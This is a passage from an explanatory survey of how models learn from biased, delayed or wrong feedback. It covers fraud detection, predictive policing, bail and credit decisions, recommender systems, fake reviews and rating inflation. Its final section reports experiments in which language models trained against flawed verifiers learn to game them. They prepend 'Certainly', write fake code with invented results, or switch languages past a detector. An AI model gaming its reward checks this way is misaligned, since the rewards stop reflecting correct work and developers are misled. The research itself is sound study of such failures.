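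Reweighting, the usual statistical remedy for a biased sample, reduced the number of fraudulent cards the investigators-only model found from 32 a day to 25 or 26. The method gives more weight to the kinds of case that the sample under-represents, which here meant giving less weight to the payments most likely to be frauds. It worked when Dal Pozzolo and colleagues drew the labelled payments at random from purchases above €500. In that case, selection depended only on the purchase amount, which was recorded in the data, and not on how fraudulent the payment looked.

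Separate training is a sensible way to handle two kinds of label, but the experiment did not test what happens when labels are wrong. The late labels all arrived in full after the delay, so no model was trained to treat the 700 unreported frauds as legitimate purchases. The company's final labels also treat undisputed payments as genuine, so if a model flagged a theft that the cardholder had overlooked, the test would have counted it as a false alarm.

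### When records depend on where people look

Checking only the cases a model rates most suspicious can also create a feedback loop, in which the fraud found there leads the model to flag similar cases again. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this kind of loop mathematically for police patrols.

The model has one officer and two districts. An urn holds a red ball for each crime on file in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Each morning the department draws a ball to decide where to send the officer, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of that colour.

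Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Dividing the patrols in proportion to crime would put the officer in B on 52.4% of days. But if the department started with that division, 54.8% of the newly recorded crimes would come from B, because the officer goes there more often and also finds slightly more per visit. The urn would then send the officer to B a little more often, and B's share of new records would rise again. Ensign and colleagues prove that all the patrols eventually go to B. If the two districts have the same crime rate, the final division depends on the old records and on early luck, and the department never learns that the rates are the same.

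Every entry in this file is true. The officer finds crime at the real rate and has no prejudice against either district. The error comes from treating the number of crimes found as a measure of crime without adjusting for the number of visits.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol, a commercial program that police in Los Angeles and elsewhere used, with historical records and estimates of drug use from Oakland. In one comparison, the busier of two areas should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but the urn model sent it all of them. PredPol's results varied wildly from one run to the next and did not settle on the right share. The simulation therefore gives good reason to distrust PredPol's estimates when it learns from its own patrols, but it does not show PredPol settling on one area for every patrol, as the simpler urn model did.

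Crimes that residents report can enter the file wherever the officer is. If the department gives them the same weight as crimes that officers discover, the paper's formula puts the busier area's share at about 60%, close to the correct 56.7%. This is a big improvement, but it assumes that residents' reports reflect the true crime rate in both areas, and Ensign and colleagues point to considerable evidence that they do not. Similarly, cardholders' disputes can reveal frauds that a fraud detector ranked as safe, although they arrive late.

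The department can correct this loop by discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often it patrols each district. If 90% of patrols go to A, it discards 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. The extra visits to A then no longer inflate its total, and in the simulations both the urn and PredPol moved close to the right division of patrols. The correction requires every district to have a known, nonzero chance of a visit. A fraud team that always checks only the 100 riskiest cards gives the others no chance of a check, so adjusting its records cannot make up for the calls it never made.

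### Blocked payments and refused loans

A blocked payment never leads to a dispute, so the company doesn't learn whether the attempt came from a thief or from an honest customer who used another card instead. Suppose people attempt 1,000 payments at an online shop, 300 of them fraudulent, and the system blocks 400, including 250 of the frauds. If the company trains only on the 600 payments that go through, 50 of which are frauds, the shop's fraud rate appears to be about 8%. If it also labels every blocked payment as fraud, the rate appears to be 45%. The true rate is 30%, but the company can't calculate it without knowing how many of the blocked payments were frauds.

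*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him. Judges may also notice things missing from the file, such as whether a defendant's family came to court. Released defendants may then be safer than jailed ones with identical files, in which case a model trained on the released defendants will underestimate the risk of releasing the others. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded factors distorts both a model's predictions and any test of them.

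Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial solution to this problem, which works if a court assigns cases to judges at random and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 70. An evaluator takes the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes the court knows, has the model pick the 20 it would have jailed, and compares the remaining 70 with the 70 the strict judge released. Because the two judges had similar caseloads, a lower failure rate in the model's group suggests that the model chose better. The method cannot evaluate a model that releases more people than the most lenient judge did, and the court still doesn't know how the ten defendants whom that judge jailed would have behaved.

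Without such a comparison, the data give only a range. If a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and seven fail to return, releasing all 100 would have led to between seven and 37 failures. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains ranges in a more general setting where the judge knew things that weren't in the file. To get a single figure, it has to assume that released and jailed defendants with the same file carry the same risk, and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release. The second assumption often fails too. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that defendants whom every judge would jail never appear in the labelled data.

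### Guessing how refused applicants would have behaved

Lenders have worked on this problem for decades and call it reject inference, which means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. The simplest methods assume that refused applicants would have behaved like accepted applicants with similar files. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, argue that the two groups may differ too much for this assumption to hold, and prefer to infer outcomes only for refused applicants who closely resemble accepted ones. A lender can also buy data on how applicants it refused repaid loans they got elsewhere. These data record actual repayment, but they leave out anyone whom every lender refused.

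Statisticians distinguish two cases, which *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) sets out for credit. In the easier one, the lender's decision depended only on recorded information, so accepted applicants can stand in for refused ones with the same details. In the other, the decision also depended on something unrecorded that is related to repayment, such as a loan officer's impression at an interview. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) calls the second case the most relevant, and says that the inference then depends entirely on expert judgement that nobody can test. It can't be tested because the lender's records would be the same whether refused applicants of a certain type would have defaulted 20% or 50% of the time.

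*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) shows how wide the uncertainty can be. It estimates how much a German bank, which accepted about 4,000 of 9,780 applications, favoured people who would repay over people who would not, beyond what their files explain. The best estimate is that the odds of acceptance were 939 times higher for good risks, but the data are compatible with anything from 1.6 times to about 630,000 times, and even that range is approximate. The lower end would mean that refused applicants were much like accepted ones with similar files, and the upper end that the bank had picked out nearly all the future defaulters in a way its records do not show.

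A characteristic that predicts repayment but played no part in the bank's decision would narrow the range. None of the 13 characteristics on file qualified. The paper proves that this is to be expected when a lender selects applicants with a score designed to predict default, because the score already uses whatever available information predicts default. The bank also accepted only 6.5% of new customers, compared with 63.4% of existing ones. Reweighting the accepted applicants to correct for this would mean letting one of them stand for 307 people, and would make the bank's 4,000 loans about as informative as 340 loans to applicants chosen at random.

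Specialists still disagree about whether reject inference helps in practice. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some attribute any benefit to chance, while others report moderate gains. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *The Illusion of Improvement*, tested several methods on three real datasets and found that a lender could easily mistake failure for success, because accuracy improved over repeated retraining while recall, the share of defaulters that the model caught, collapsed. For example, a model that predicts repayment for everyone catches no defaulters, but its accuracy rises from 90% to 95% if stricter lending reduces defaults from 10% to 5%.

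Applicants also change after a lender sets its approval threshold. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proves, in a mathematical model of lending, that a lender that never approves anyone below its threshold can settle on one that is too high. People below the threshold may have become better risks, but the lender cannot discover this unless it lends to some of them, for instance by approving a few at random.

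A low credit score can cause the default it predicts. In *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, Duarte and Fonseca (2026) used a 14-day cut-off in how scoring companies count lenders' inquiries to compare people who were otherwise alike. One additional counted inquiry lowered a person's score by five points on average. This did not affect defaults among people with clean records, but it raised the two-year default rate by 3.2 percentage points among people with earlier negative marks. For this second group, at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default was self-fulfilling. A company that judges its score by how well it separates defaulters from other people has no reason to prevent this, because each default the score causes makes the score look better. The radiotherapy model's AUC rose for a similar reason.

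Companies that block payments have begun to try similar inference with language models. In a test reported in *SR-Fraud* (2026), an agent that used inferred labels for blocked payments caught 12.3 percentage points more of the frauds than a model that was never updated. With the true labels, the gain was 15.0 points. The inferred labels therefore gave most of the benefit of the true ones, but *SR-Fraud* cautions that this does not mean the individual labels were correct.

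*Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a language model to write the reward for a system that decides which payments to block. The reward covered approved payments, which had labels, and unlabeled payments that an older system had blocked. Over four months of later data, the new system's precision, weighted by the money involved, was 6.83 points higher than that of the company's existing model and 3.36 points higher than that of a version trained only on approved payments. But the rewards for blocked payments come from newer models' risk scores, so one model's prediction serves as another's outcome, as it did for bomb damage. If the older system blocked payments for reasons that the newer models cannot detect, its bias can remain in the reward.

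### False disputes and adaptable thieves

Some cardholders falsely report fraud on purpose. For example, a cardholder may receive a parcel, tell her bank that she never ordered it, and get her money back. Others dispute genuine purchases by mistake, because they have forgotten a subscription or do not recognise the name on the statement. In both cases, if the bank accepts the dispute, it labels a genuine purchase as fraud.

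Genuine payments so outnumber frauds that even a low rate of false disputes can make a large share of the fraud labels wrong. Suppose a company handles 500,000 payments, of which 1,000 are frauds that are all eventually discovered. If cardholders wrongly dispute one genuine payment in 2,000, they add about 250 false reports. A fifth of the payments labeled fraudulent are then genuine, even though 99.95% of all the labels are correct.

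False disputes are also probably spread unevenly. They might be concentrated on downloads, where no courier can confirm delivery. Suppose thieves make 0.1% of the payments at a shop that sells video-game credits, and customers falsely dispute another 1%. The shop will look more than twice as risky as one where thieves make 0.5% of the payments and nobody files a false dispute. Many of the disputed purchases will have come from the cardholder's own phone at her usual time of day, so the model may also learn to flag ordinary behaviour.

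The harm from labelling false disputes as fraud depends on what the model is for. A shop that only wants to avoid losing money may be content to predict all disputes, true or false. A bank that uses the same labels to decide whose card to block will inconvenience honest customers who shop in the same places as people who file false disputes. Neither can easily measure the problem, since a bank that could reliably recognise false disputes would not have recorded them as fraud. Many of the published estimates come from companies that sell protection against false disputes and have an interest in high figures.

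Thieves benefit when fraud is labeled as genuine. If a thief takes small amounts that cardholders overlook, the payments are labeled genuine by default, and training on them makes the next model more likely to treat similar payments as safe. A new method of fraud can also be mislabeled for a few weeks. If the current model gives it low scores, investigators never see it, and every model retrained before the disputes arrive learns to treat it as legitimate.

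Dal Pozzolo and colleagues simulated a sudden change in both fraud and ordinary spending by joining payments from nonconsecutive months. The share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 12.5% for the model that used only late labels, and by 7.7% for the pair of models that also used investigators' labels. Fresh labels from investigators therefore seem to help a company adapt. But investigators check only payments that the existing models flag as suspicious, so a thief whose purchases look ordinary can continue until the victims read their statements.

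## What do recommender systems learn from clicks, purchases and ratings?

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, products or advertisements that each person sees, have a less definite target than fraud detection systems, because a card payment is either fraudulent or genuine even if nobody ever finds out which. Their operators would like to know what interests people, but they mostly record what people do. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter (now X) ranked posts in April 2023 by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering on a post for at least two minutes. A user may linger on a post because it interests her or because something else has distracted her.

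Treating a click as a sign of interest can lead to two kinds of error. A false positive occurs when someone clicks on an item they did not want, and a false negative occurs when someone does not click on an item they would have liked.

Position on the page causes many false negatives. Suppose 90% of visitors to a video site notice the video at the top of the page and 20% notice the one at the bottom. Of the visitors who notice each video, 20% click on the top one and 40% click on the bottom one. The site records 18 clicks per 100 visits for the top video and 8 for the bottom one, so a model that learns from these figures will keep the less appealing video at the top. If the site knew how often people notice each position, perhaps by shuffling the order for a few visitors, it could divide the click rates by those figures and recover the 20% and the 40%. It could not do this for a video it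 never shows, just as lenders cannot observe whether an applicant they all refuse would have repaid.

Curiosity causes false positives, which are clicks on articles the reader doesn't want. Suppose 10% of readers click on a plain headline and all of them want the article. A teasing headline attracts 5% who want the article and another 10% who close it within seconds. The teasing headline gets 15 clicks per 100 readers instead of 10, but satisfies half as many people. This error is exploitable because the system can get more clicks by promoting teasing headlines, and publishers will soon write more of them.

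### When the recommendation causes the click

A recommendation can make someone click without changing how interested she is. Pagan and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 users and a single item, such as a video. Each user had a fixed level of interest between 0 and 1, which averaged 0.7 in one group and 0.3 in the other. A model used each user's past clicks to predict how likely she was to click, and the platform recommended the video if the prediction was above 0.5. A recommendation raised the chance of a click by 20%, and the absence of one lowered it by 20%. The platform then recorded whether she clicked and retrained the model with the new data added.

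The model was unbiased at the start. After about 10,000 steps, its predictions had settled about 0.2 too high for the more interested group and 0.2 too low for the other. A real difference of 0.4 between the groups' average interest would therefore look like about 0.8.

Every click in the file was real, and the retrained model predicted clicks well. Testing the model on new clicks would not expose the error, because the platform's own recommendations would have influenced those clicks too. The error was visible only because the simulation included each user's true interest, which no real platform can look up.

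The error also stopped growing, unlike the false alarms in the hospital simulations described earlier. This is probably because more extreme predictions hardly changed the recommendations. Most of the keener group were above the threshold from the start, so raising their predictions from 0.7 to 0.9 did not change their recommendation or the push it gave them. The final error is about as large as the push that Pagan and colleagues assumed, so the simulation shows how the error arises but not how large it is on any real platform.

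In another version, recommendations changed the users' interests. Users who started with a high interest received the video and became more interested, while the others lost interest. The two groups again moved apart, but this time the clicks accurately reflected what users had come to like. A platform that had only the clicks would find it hard to tell whether it had misunderstood its users or changed their interests.

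Pagan and colleagues also simulated a platform that learned about a user's interest only when it recommended the video to her. The model's predictions soon became accurate for the more interested group but stayed wrong for much longer for the less interested group. That error was eventually corrected because random variation occasionally put a less interested user above the threshold for a recommendation. In another simulation, users who received no recommendation left, and their replacements tended to resemble the users who had stayed. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89, which would leave a real platform with little data about them.

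### Purchases that have not happened yet

Many advertisers pay only when an advertisement leads to a click or a purchase, so the platform has to predict how likely that is. The delay between a click and a purchase can range from a few milliseconds to months, according to *Display advertising* (2017). Fraud detection has the same verification latency, but advertising systems update their models much more often, sometimes every few minutes.

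Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, proposed treating a click without a purchase as undecided. Let p be the probability that a click eventually leads to a purchase, and let λ be the rate at which those purchases arrive, so that the average delay is 1/λ. There are two reasons why the platform might have seen no purchase by time e. The customer may never buy, which has probability 1 − p, or she may be going to buy but not have done so yet. If delays follow an exponential curve, the second probability is p × exp(−λe), which gives:

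probability of no purchase by time e = 1 − p + p × exp(−λe)

Suppose p is 0.2 and the average delay is five days, so λ is 0.2 per day. After one day, the platform has seen no purchase from 96% of the people who clicked, although only 80% will never buy. Someone who has not bought by then still has a 17% chance of doing so, only slightly below the initial 20%. After ten days, the chance is about 3%. Training with this formula therefore treats one day without a purchase as very weak evidence against an advertisement, and ten days without one almost like a final decision not to buy.

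Chapelle's method trains two models together, one for p, the probability that a click leads to a purchase, and one for the delay before the purchase. It discards the second after training. Because λ, the rate that sets the expected delay, can vary from case to case, the method can account for people taking longer to decide on a sofa than on a phone charger. A model that counted every click without a purchase as a failure would underestimate how often clicks on sofas lead to purchases. The method makes the strong assumption that delays follow an exponential curve, and other researchers have since proposed a version that does not need it.

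In *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019) looked for a method to run at Twitter that needed fewer computing resources than Chapelle's, which requires repeated snapshots of the data. They wanted to predict whether a user would click on a video advertisement, but the click might come a minute or a day after the advertisement appeared. Even a five-minute delay in updating the model could seriously damage its performance, so Twitter immediately entered every advertisement in the training data as "not clicked". If the user clicked later, Twitter entered the advertisement again as "clicked" and kept the first entry.

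If 100 people see an advertisement and 20 click, the file contains 100 negative entries and 20 positive ones. The share of positives is 20 out of 120, or 16.7%, rather than 20%. In general, if p is the true probability of a click and b is the share of positives in the file:

b = p / (1 + p), and therefore p = b / (1 − b)

In the example, dividing 0.167 by 0.833 gives the true figure of 0.2. The platform can train a model on the faulty file and then apply the second formula to the model's predictions.

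Since b rises whenever p does, the uncorrected predictions still rank advertisements correctly by how likely they are to be clicked. But a platform that sells advertising also needs the probabilities themselves to be accurate. Suppose one advertiser offers $1.00 per click for an advertisement with a 50% chance of a click, and another offers $2.20 for one with a 20% chance. Showing the first is worth 50 cents on average, and showing the second is worth 44 cents. The uncorrected predictions are 33.3% and 16.7%, which give values of 33 and 37 cents, so the platform would wrongly show the second. The error is much smaller when clicks are rare, since a true rate of 1% appears as 0.99%.

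Ktena and colleagues tested the correction on live traffic for a week. Revenue per thousand ad requests was 54% higher than with the uncorrected model, and the click rate on paid ads was 23% higher. Another method, which gives positive and negative entries different weights during training, did about equally well. The correction only adjusts predictions after the model has made them, so the gain presumably came from more accurate probabilities rather than a better ranking. The revenue figure may overstate the benefit, because the test ignored advertisers' budgets and revenue can also rise when a platform shows more ads.

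Ktena and colleagues trained a neural network on past Twitter data using a third method, which treats the early negatives as unlabeled cases. It was as accurate as the other two methods on that data, but became unstable within two days of going live. The formula made almost no difference on a public dataset of purchases that followed clicks.

The formula also assumes that the late clicks have already reached the file. When a new campaign starts, the file immediately records every advertisement shown as a negative, but many of the clicks have not yet arrived. The share of positives is then lower than p / (1 + p), so the corrected prediction is too low. Ktena and colleagues acknowledge that the model always learns from the false negatives before it learns from the clicks that contradict them.

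Newer systems often compromise between waiting and labeling immediately, which *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes as a trade-off between accurate labels and fresh data. They may hold each case for a short time, label it, and correct statistically for purchases that arrive later. *Real Negatives Matter* (2021) presents a method used in advertising by Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. The method re-enters confirmed negatives as well as late purchases in the data, then reweights the data. It raised the rate of purchases by more than 6% in several settings. None of these methods can recover a purchase that is never recorded, such as when a customer sees an advertisement on her phone and buys the product in a shop.

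### Reviews for sale

Sellers can also pay for purchases and praise that do not reflect real interest. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) studied private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. On a typical day in 2020, they found about 23 of these groups, with some 16,000 members each. A recruit buys the product, posts a five-star review and gets a refund from the seller. For about 15% of the products, the seller also offered a commission, averaging about $6.

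Amazon labels the review a "verified purchase" because the reviewer has bought the product. Sellers avoid detection by telling recruits to search for particular words and find the product in the results, instead of sending them a link. Amazon's records can then contain a search, a purchase and a five-star rating from someone who may never have opened the box. Checking the ratings against sales would not reveal the problem, since the same payment produced both.

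Research assistants identified about 1,500 products in the groups between October 2019 and June 2020, and He and colleagues tracked these products on Amazon. After recruiting began, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled, and their average rating rose from about 4.3 stars to 4.5. The rating fell back within two to four weeks. The products also moved up in Amazon's search results, and they kept most of that gain for at least two months after recruiting stopped, even though the higher ratings had disappeared and sales were falling.

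Many sellers cut their prices or bought more advertising at the same time, so the rise in sales might have had other causes. He and colleagues isolated the effect of the fake reviews using a purge in March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. They compared 74 products whose sellers had started recruiting around that time, and so gained few reviews, with similar products from the other 1,307. The 74 products ended up with sales ranks about 45% higher than products that benefited from their fake reviews, and a higher rank number means lower sales.

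Amazon deleted about 43% of the reviews of the products in the study. The deletions seem well targeted, but they came late. Half of the deleted reviews had been up for at least 53 days, whereas half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. A recommender retrained every week would have learned from many of the fake reviews before Amazon removed them. Deleting a review also may not remove its other effects, and He and colleagues suggest that Amazon could lower a product's search position as a further penalty.

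Some economists have argued that fake reviews could be fairly harmless, or even useful. In their models, sellers of good products gain the most from early attention because later customers will confirm the praise, so buying reviews works much like advertising. The products in the study averaged 4.4 stars when He and colleagues first saw their sellers recruiting reviewers, compared with 4.2 for competing products, though earlier fake reviews may have raised their average.

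The reviews posted after recruiting stopped support the less charitable view. The share of one-star reviews rose, and new ratings fell below their level at the start of the campaign. For products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when recruiting began, more than a fifth of new reviews two months after it ended gave one star. Some customers who left these reviews may have been trying to lower an inflated average rather than describe the product, but that would also suggest they felt misled.

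Sellers of poor products also have more financial reason to buy fake reviews. He and colleagues calculate that if a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, a fake review pays for itself when it brings in 2.4 extra sales. A better version that costs $20 to make would need 8.1.

People can also coordinate for reasons other than profit. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) proposes ways for music-streaming users to act together so that the recommender gives emerging artists a fairer share of attention. A platform might reasonably see this as manipulation, since the users' behaviour would no longer show only what they want to hear. The users might answer that the platform's records already underrated those artists.

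### Why ratings rise when satisfaction does not

Ratings can become too favourable even when nobody pays for them. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) examined an online marketplace where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and graphic design. The average public rating of workers rose from 3.74 stars at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. Average ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces they had data on.

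The workers might simply have improved. To test this, Filippas and colleagues used a second question that the platform had introduced for its own purposes. Employers answered it privately, and the platform told them that neither workers nor other employers would see the answer. Over the following months, the private scores fell while the public ratings of the same jobs rose slightly. The private answers also show how dissatisfied employers behaved in public:

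| Private answer to "Would you hire this worker again?" | Share of employers | Share of these who gave more than 4.75 stars in public |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | 95.7% |
| Probably yes | 19.4% | 71.3% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 34.3% |
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 15.7% |

To compare ratings over a longer period, Filippas and colleagues trained a model on early written comments to predict the number of stars from the text, then applied it to later comments. The text had become more positive, but much less so than the stars, and they concluded that lower standards explained more than half of the rise in ratings over six years. An earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), put the share at no less than 35% to 45%. Employers who called a worker's performance "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

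Filippas and colleagues attribute the trend to employers' reluctance to give bad ratings. An employer may fear an angry reply or may not want to damage someone's career. As high ratings become normal, four stars begins to look like a warning, so an employer who wants to avoid doing harm has to give five, which makes four stars look even worse.

After ten months, the platform began to publish averages of the private scores, grouped so that a worker usually could not tell who had given which score. Employers therefore had little reason to fear retaliation, but their scores could now affect a worker's future. The scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments changed little. This suggests that reluctance to harm workers is enough to inflate ratings, even when the rater's name is hidden, and that ratings may become less honest once a platform uses them in ways that affect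 workers.

Inflated ratings can still contain useful information. If we treat the private answers as the truth and count a public rating above 4.75 stars as a reported success, the table implies that 90% of satisfied employers and 26% of dissatisfied ones reported a success. Youden's index (J) is then about 0.64, so a system could still learn from these ratings, though more slowly, if the errors were random. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about eBay. In its model, fitted to eBay data and a survey, buyers could identify a seller's type with more than 95% probability after 25 transactions, despite the biased ratings.

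But the errors are partly systematic, because they depend on when the employer gave the rating. A model trained on all the years together would learn to rate recent workers above earlier ones, partly because standards had fallen. Comparing workers only with others from the same period would avoid this mistake. Employers may also be kinder to some workers than to others. Filippas and colleagues expect more inflation where employers and workers deal with each other personally, so a worker who chats with clients may receive more undeserved stars than one who only delivers files.

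### What people click on and what they say they want

Milli and colleagues measured the difference between engagement and stated preference directly. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. A browser extension hid the feed while it collected the posts. Users then rated all the posts in random order, including on whether they wanted to see posts like these on Twitter.

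The engagement-based algorithm selected posts that expressed more anger than those in the chronological set, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Its selection also left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Users said they wanted the algorithm's political posts less than the chronological ones, by 0.18.

Across all topics, however, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations. Those posts made them happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Engagement was therefore some guide to what people want, but it failed for political posts. A platform that checked only average satisfaction would have found a small improvement and missed that failure.

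Milli and colleagues then used the survey answers to build a third feed of the ten posts each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side remained about as common. Some people evidently want to read attacks on their opponents and will say so when asked. Surveys can give a platform a more accurate picture of what users want, but the platform still has to decide whether to provide it.

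Milli and colleagues got better results with a small change to how the third feed broke ties. When a user wanted several posts equally, the feed chose the ones without hostility towards opponents instead of picking at random. This greatly reduced hostile posts without increasing the share from the user's own side. Each feed drew on only about twenty posts per person, roughly half of which the engagement algorithm had selected, so the results could differ if a platform ranked everything available. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

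The study covers immediate reactions, which may not last. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on users' political hostility over periods of up to three months. Those experiments could not capture how a ranking system slowly changes what people write. If angry posts reach more readers, people may write more of them, and chronological feeds will then contain more angry posts too.

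Stated preferences are difficult to use because few users answer surveys or press a "not interested" button, just as few people rate a chatbot's answers. Platforms have engagement data for every user, so most still rank mainly by engagement. Milli and others have proposed a method that uses passive signals, such as viewing time, only as far as they predict what users say they want. This makes good use of a few answers, but it depends on respondents being similar to other users.

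Milli and colleagues also describe a proposal to learn from whether people return to the platform. Someone who regrets an hour of viewing may have clicked constantly during that hour but come back less often afterwards. But a return takes longer to observe than a click, and it follows hundreds of posts, so it is weak evidence of which ones the user valued. People may also return out of habit. Twitter's own tests found that the engagement-based feed made users spend more time on the platform than the chronological one did, even though they hardly preferred its posts.

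## What do language models learn in experiments with deliberately wrong feedback?

Researchers who train a language model on arithmetic know the right answer to every problem, whereas platforms can't look up what their users really wanted. The researchers can therefore corrupt the feedback on purpose, one kind of error at a time, and measure what the model learns from it.

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning with a verifier, which gives each of the model's answers a reward of 1 or 0. The verifier may compare the final answer with an answer key, run the model's program against tests, or use another language model to judge the answer. Gupta and Joshi report that answer keys mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, often just written in another format or notation. Tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs, because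 they leave out some inputs. Language models also tend to accept wrong answers.

### Rewards reversed for whole questions

In the experiment mentioned earlier, from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500, a widely used mathematics test, even though rewards were reversed on 40% of the training questions. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of them. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing either, as the rule about Youden's index (J) predicts.

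Qwen2.5-7B may have had little left to learn. Lv and colleagues also rewarded it only for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, without checking its answers, and its best score was over 70%. If training mainly brought out a skill the model already had, many rewards that encouraged it to write out its reasoning would have helped, including unreliable ones.

The test problems may also have been familiar to the model. Gupta and Joshi report that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B reconstructed 3.8%. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), researchers trained the Qwen model on newly generated calculations that it could not have seen. Its performance improved steadily with correct rewards, made small, unstable gains at best with random or incorrect rewards, and collapsed with reversed rewards.

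Tolerance of wrong labels also varies by subject. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted, but did worse on problems about graphs (networks) once half were corrupted. Llama did worse in mathematics and science at the same level. In mathematics, Llama learned the wrong answers almost as fast as the right ones, so its training reward hardly changed as the corruption increased, and a developer could not have detected the problem from that reward alone.

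In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) put wrong answers that a model had produced into the answer key and found no safe level of error. According to Gupta and Joshi, average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when a tenth of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. These errors are systematic because they depend on the question and match mistakes that a model is likely to make. Gupta and Joshi think this difference in the type of error explains most of the disagreement with Lv and colleagues.

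### Rewarding a word instead of the answer

A reversed question gives a model no trick that it can use on other questions. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built verifiers with errors that a model could learn to trigger. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each verifier made one built-in kind of mistake and otherwise judged answers correctly. After 500 training steps, the researchers tested the models on 500 new sums, with 16 attempts at each.

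| The verifier's mistake | Qwen: correct attempts | OLMo: correct attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rewards half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Refuses half of correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Refuses correct answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rewards wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Rewards any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
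| Rewards any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| (Model before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score by a few points and OLMo's by more. OLMo's score fell most when the verifier rejected correct answers (false negatives), whereas Rad and colleagues found false positives more harmful on programming problems. OLMo's result fits the earlier calculation that false negatives do more damage once a model is usually right, although Qwen's results don't show this pattern.

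Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid them. The models stopped using the formatting mark that triggered them and then learned arithmetic as usual. Even a verifier that rejected every correct answer in English only delayed learning, because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo found a way past the language detector.

The two trigger words had very different effects. With "Certainly", the models put the word in front of an otherwise normal calculation. Soon nearly every answer earned a reward, whether or not the sum was right, so the reward no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones and accuracy stopped rising. With "python", the models began to write what looked like computer code, followed by an invented result. They could not run the code, so the result was usually wrong. The reward strengthened this habit until the models had lost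 even the ability they started with.

The plateau at 64.3% may reflect little new skill. A language model chooses each word partly at random, and turning down that randomness alone raised the untrained Qwen model from 20.6% to 53.3%. The model trained with "Certainly" could still do the sums. It solved 90% of them at least once in 16 attempts, almost the same as the model trained with correct rewards, while the model trained with "python" solved 4%.

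A verifier that accepts fewer wrong answers can still do more harm in training. Egashira and colleagues found that models ended up worse when the verifier accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, than when it accepted them on both sides. The one-sided rule probably pushed the models towards consistently guessing too high or too low. Comparing the verifiers' error rates before training would have wrongly suggested that the one-sided verifier was less harmful.

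### Predicting which triggers do damage

To explain the difference between the two words, Egashira and colleagues measured how good a model's answers tend to be when they contain a given trigger. They call this the trigger's conditional advantage and calculate it from the untrained model's answers:

conditional advantage = average of (true reward − group average) / standard deviation, over all answers that contain the trigger

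Suppose a model answers a problem ten times and gets two right. The average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each right answer has an advantage of 2 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.5. A trigger that appears in one right answer and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of 0.75, the average of 2 and −0.5. A trigger that appears only in wrong answers has a conditional advantage of −0.5.

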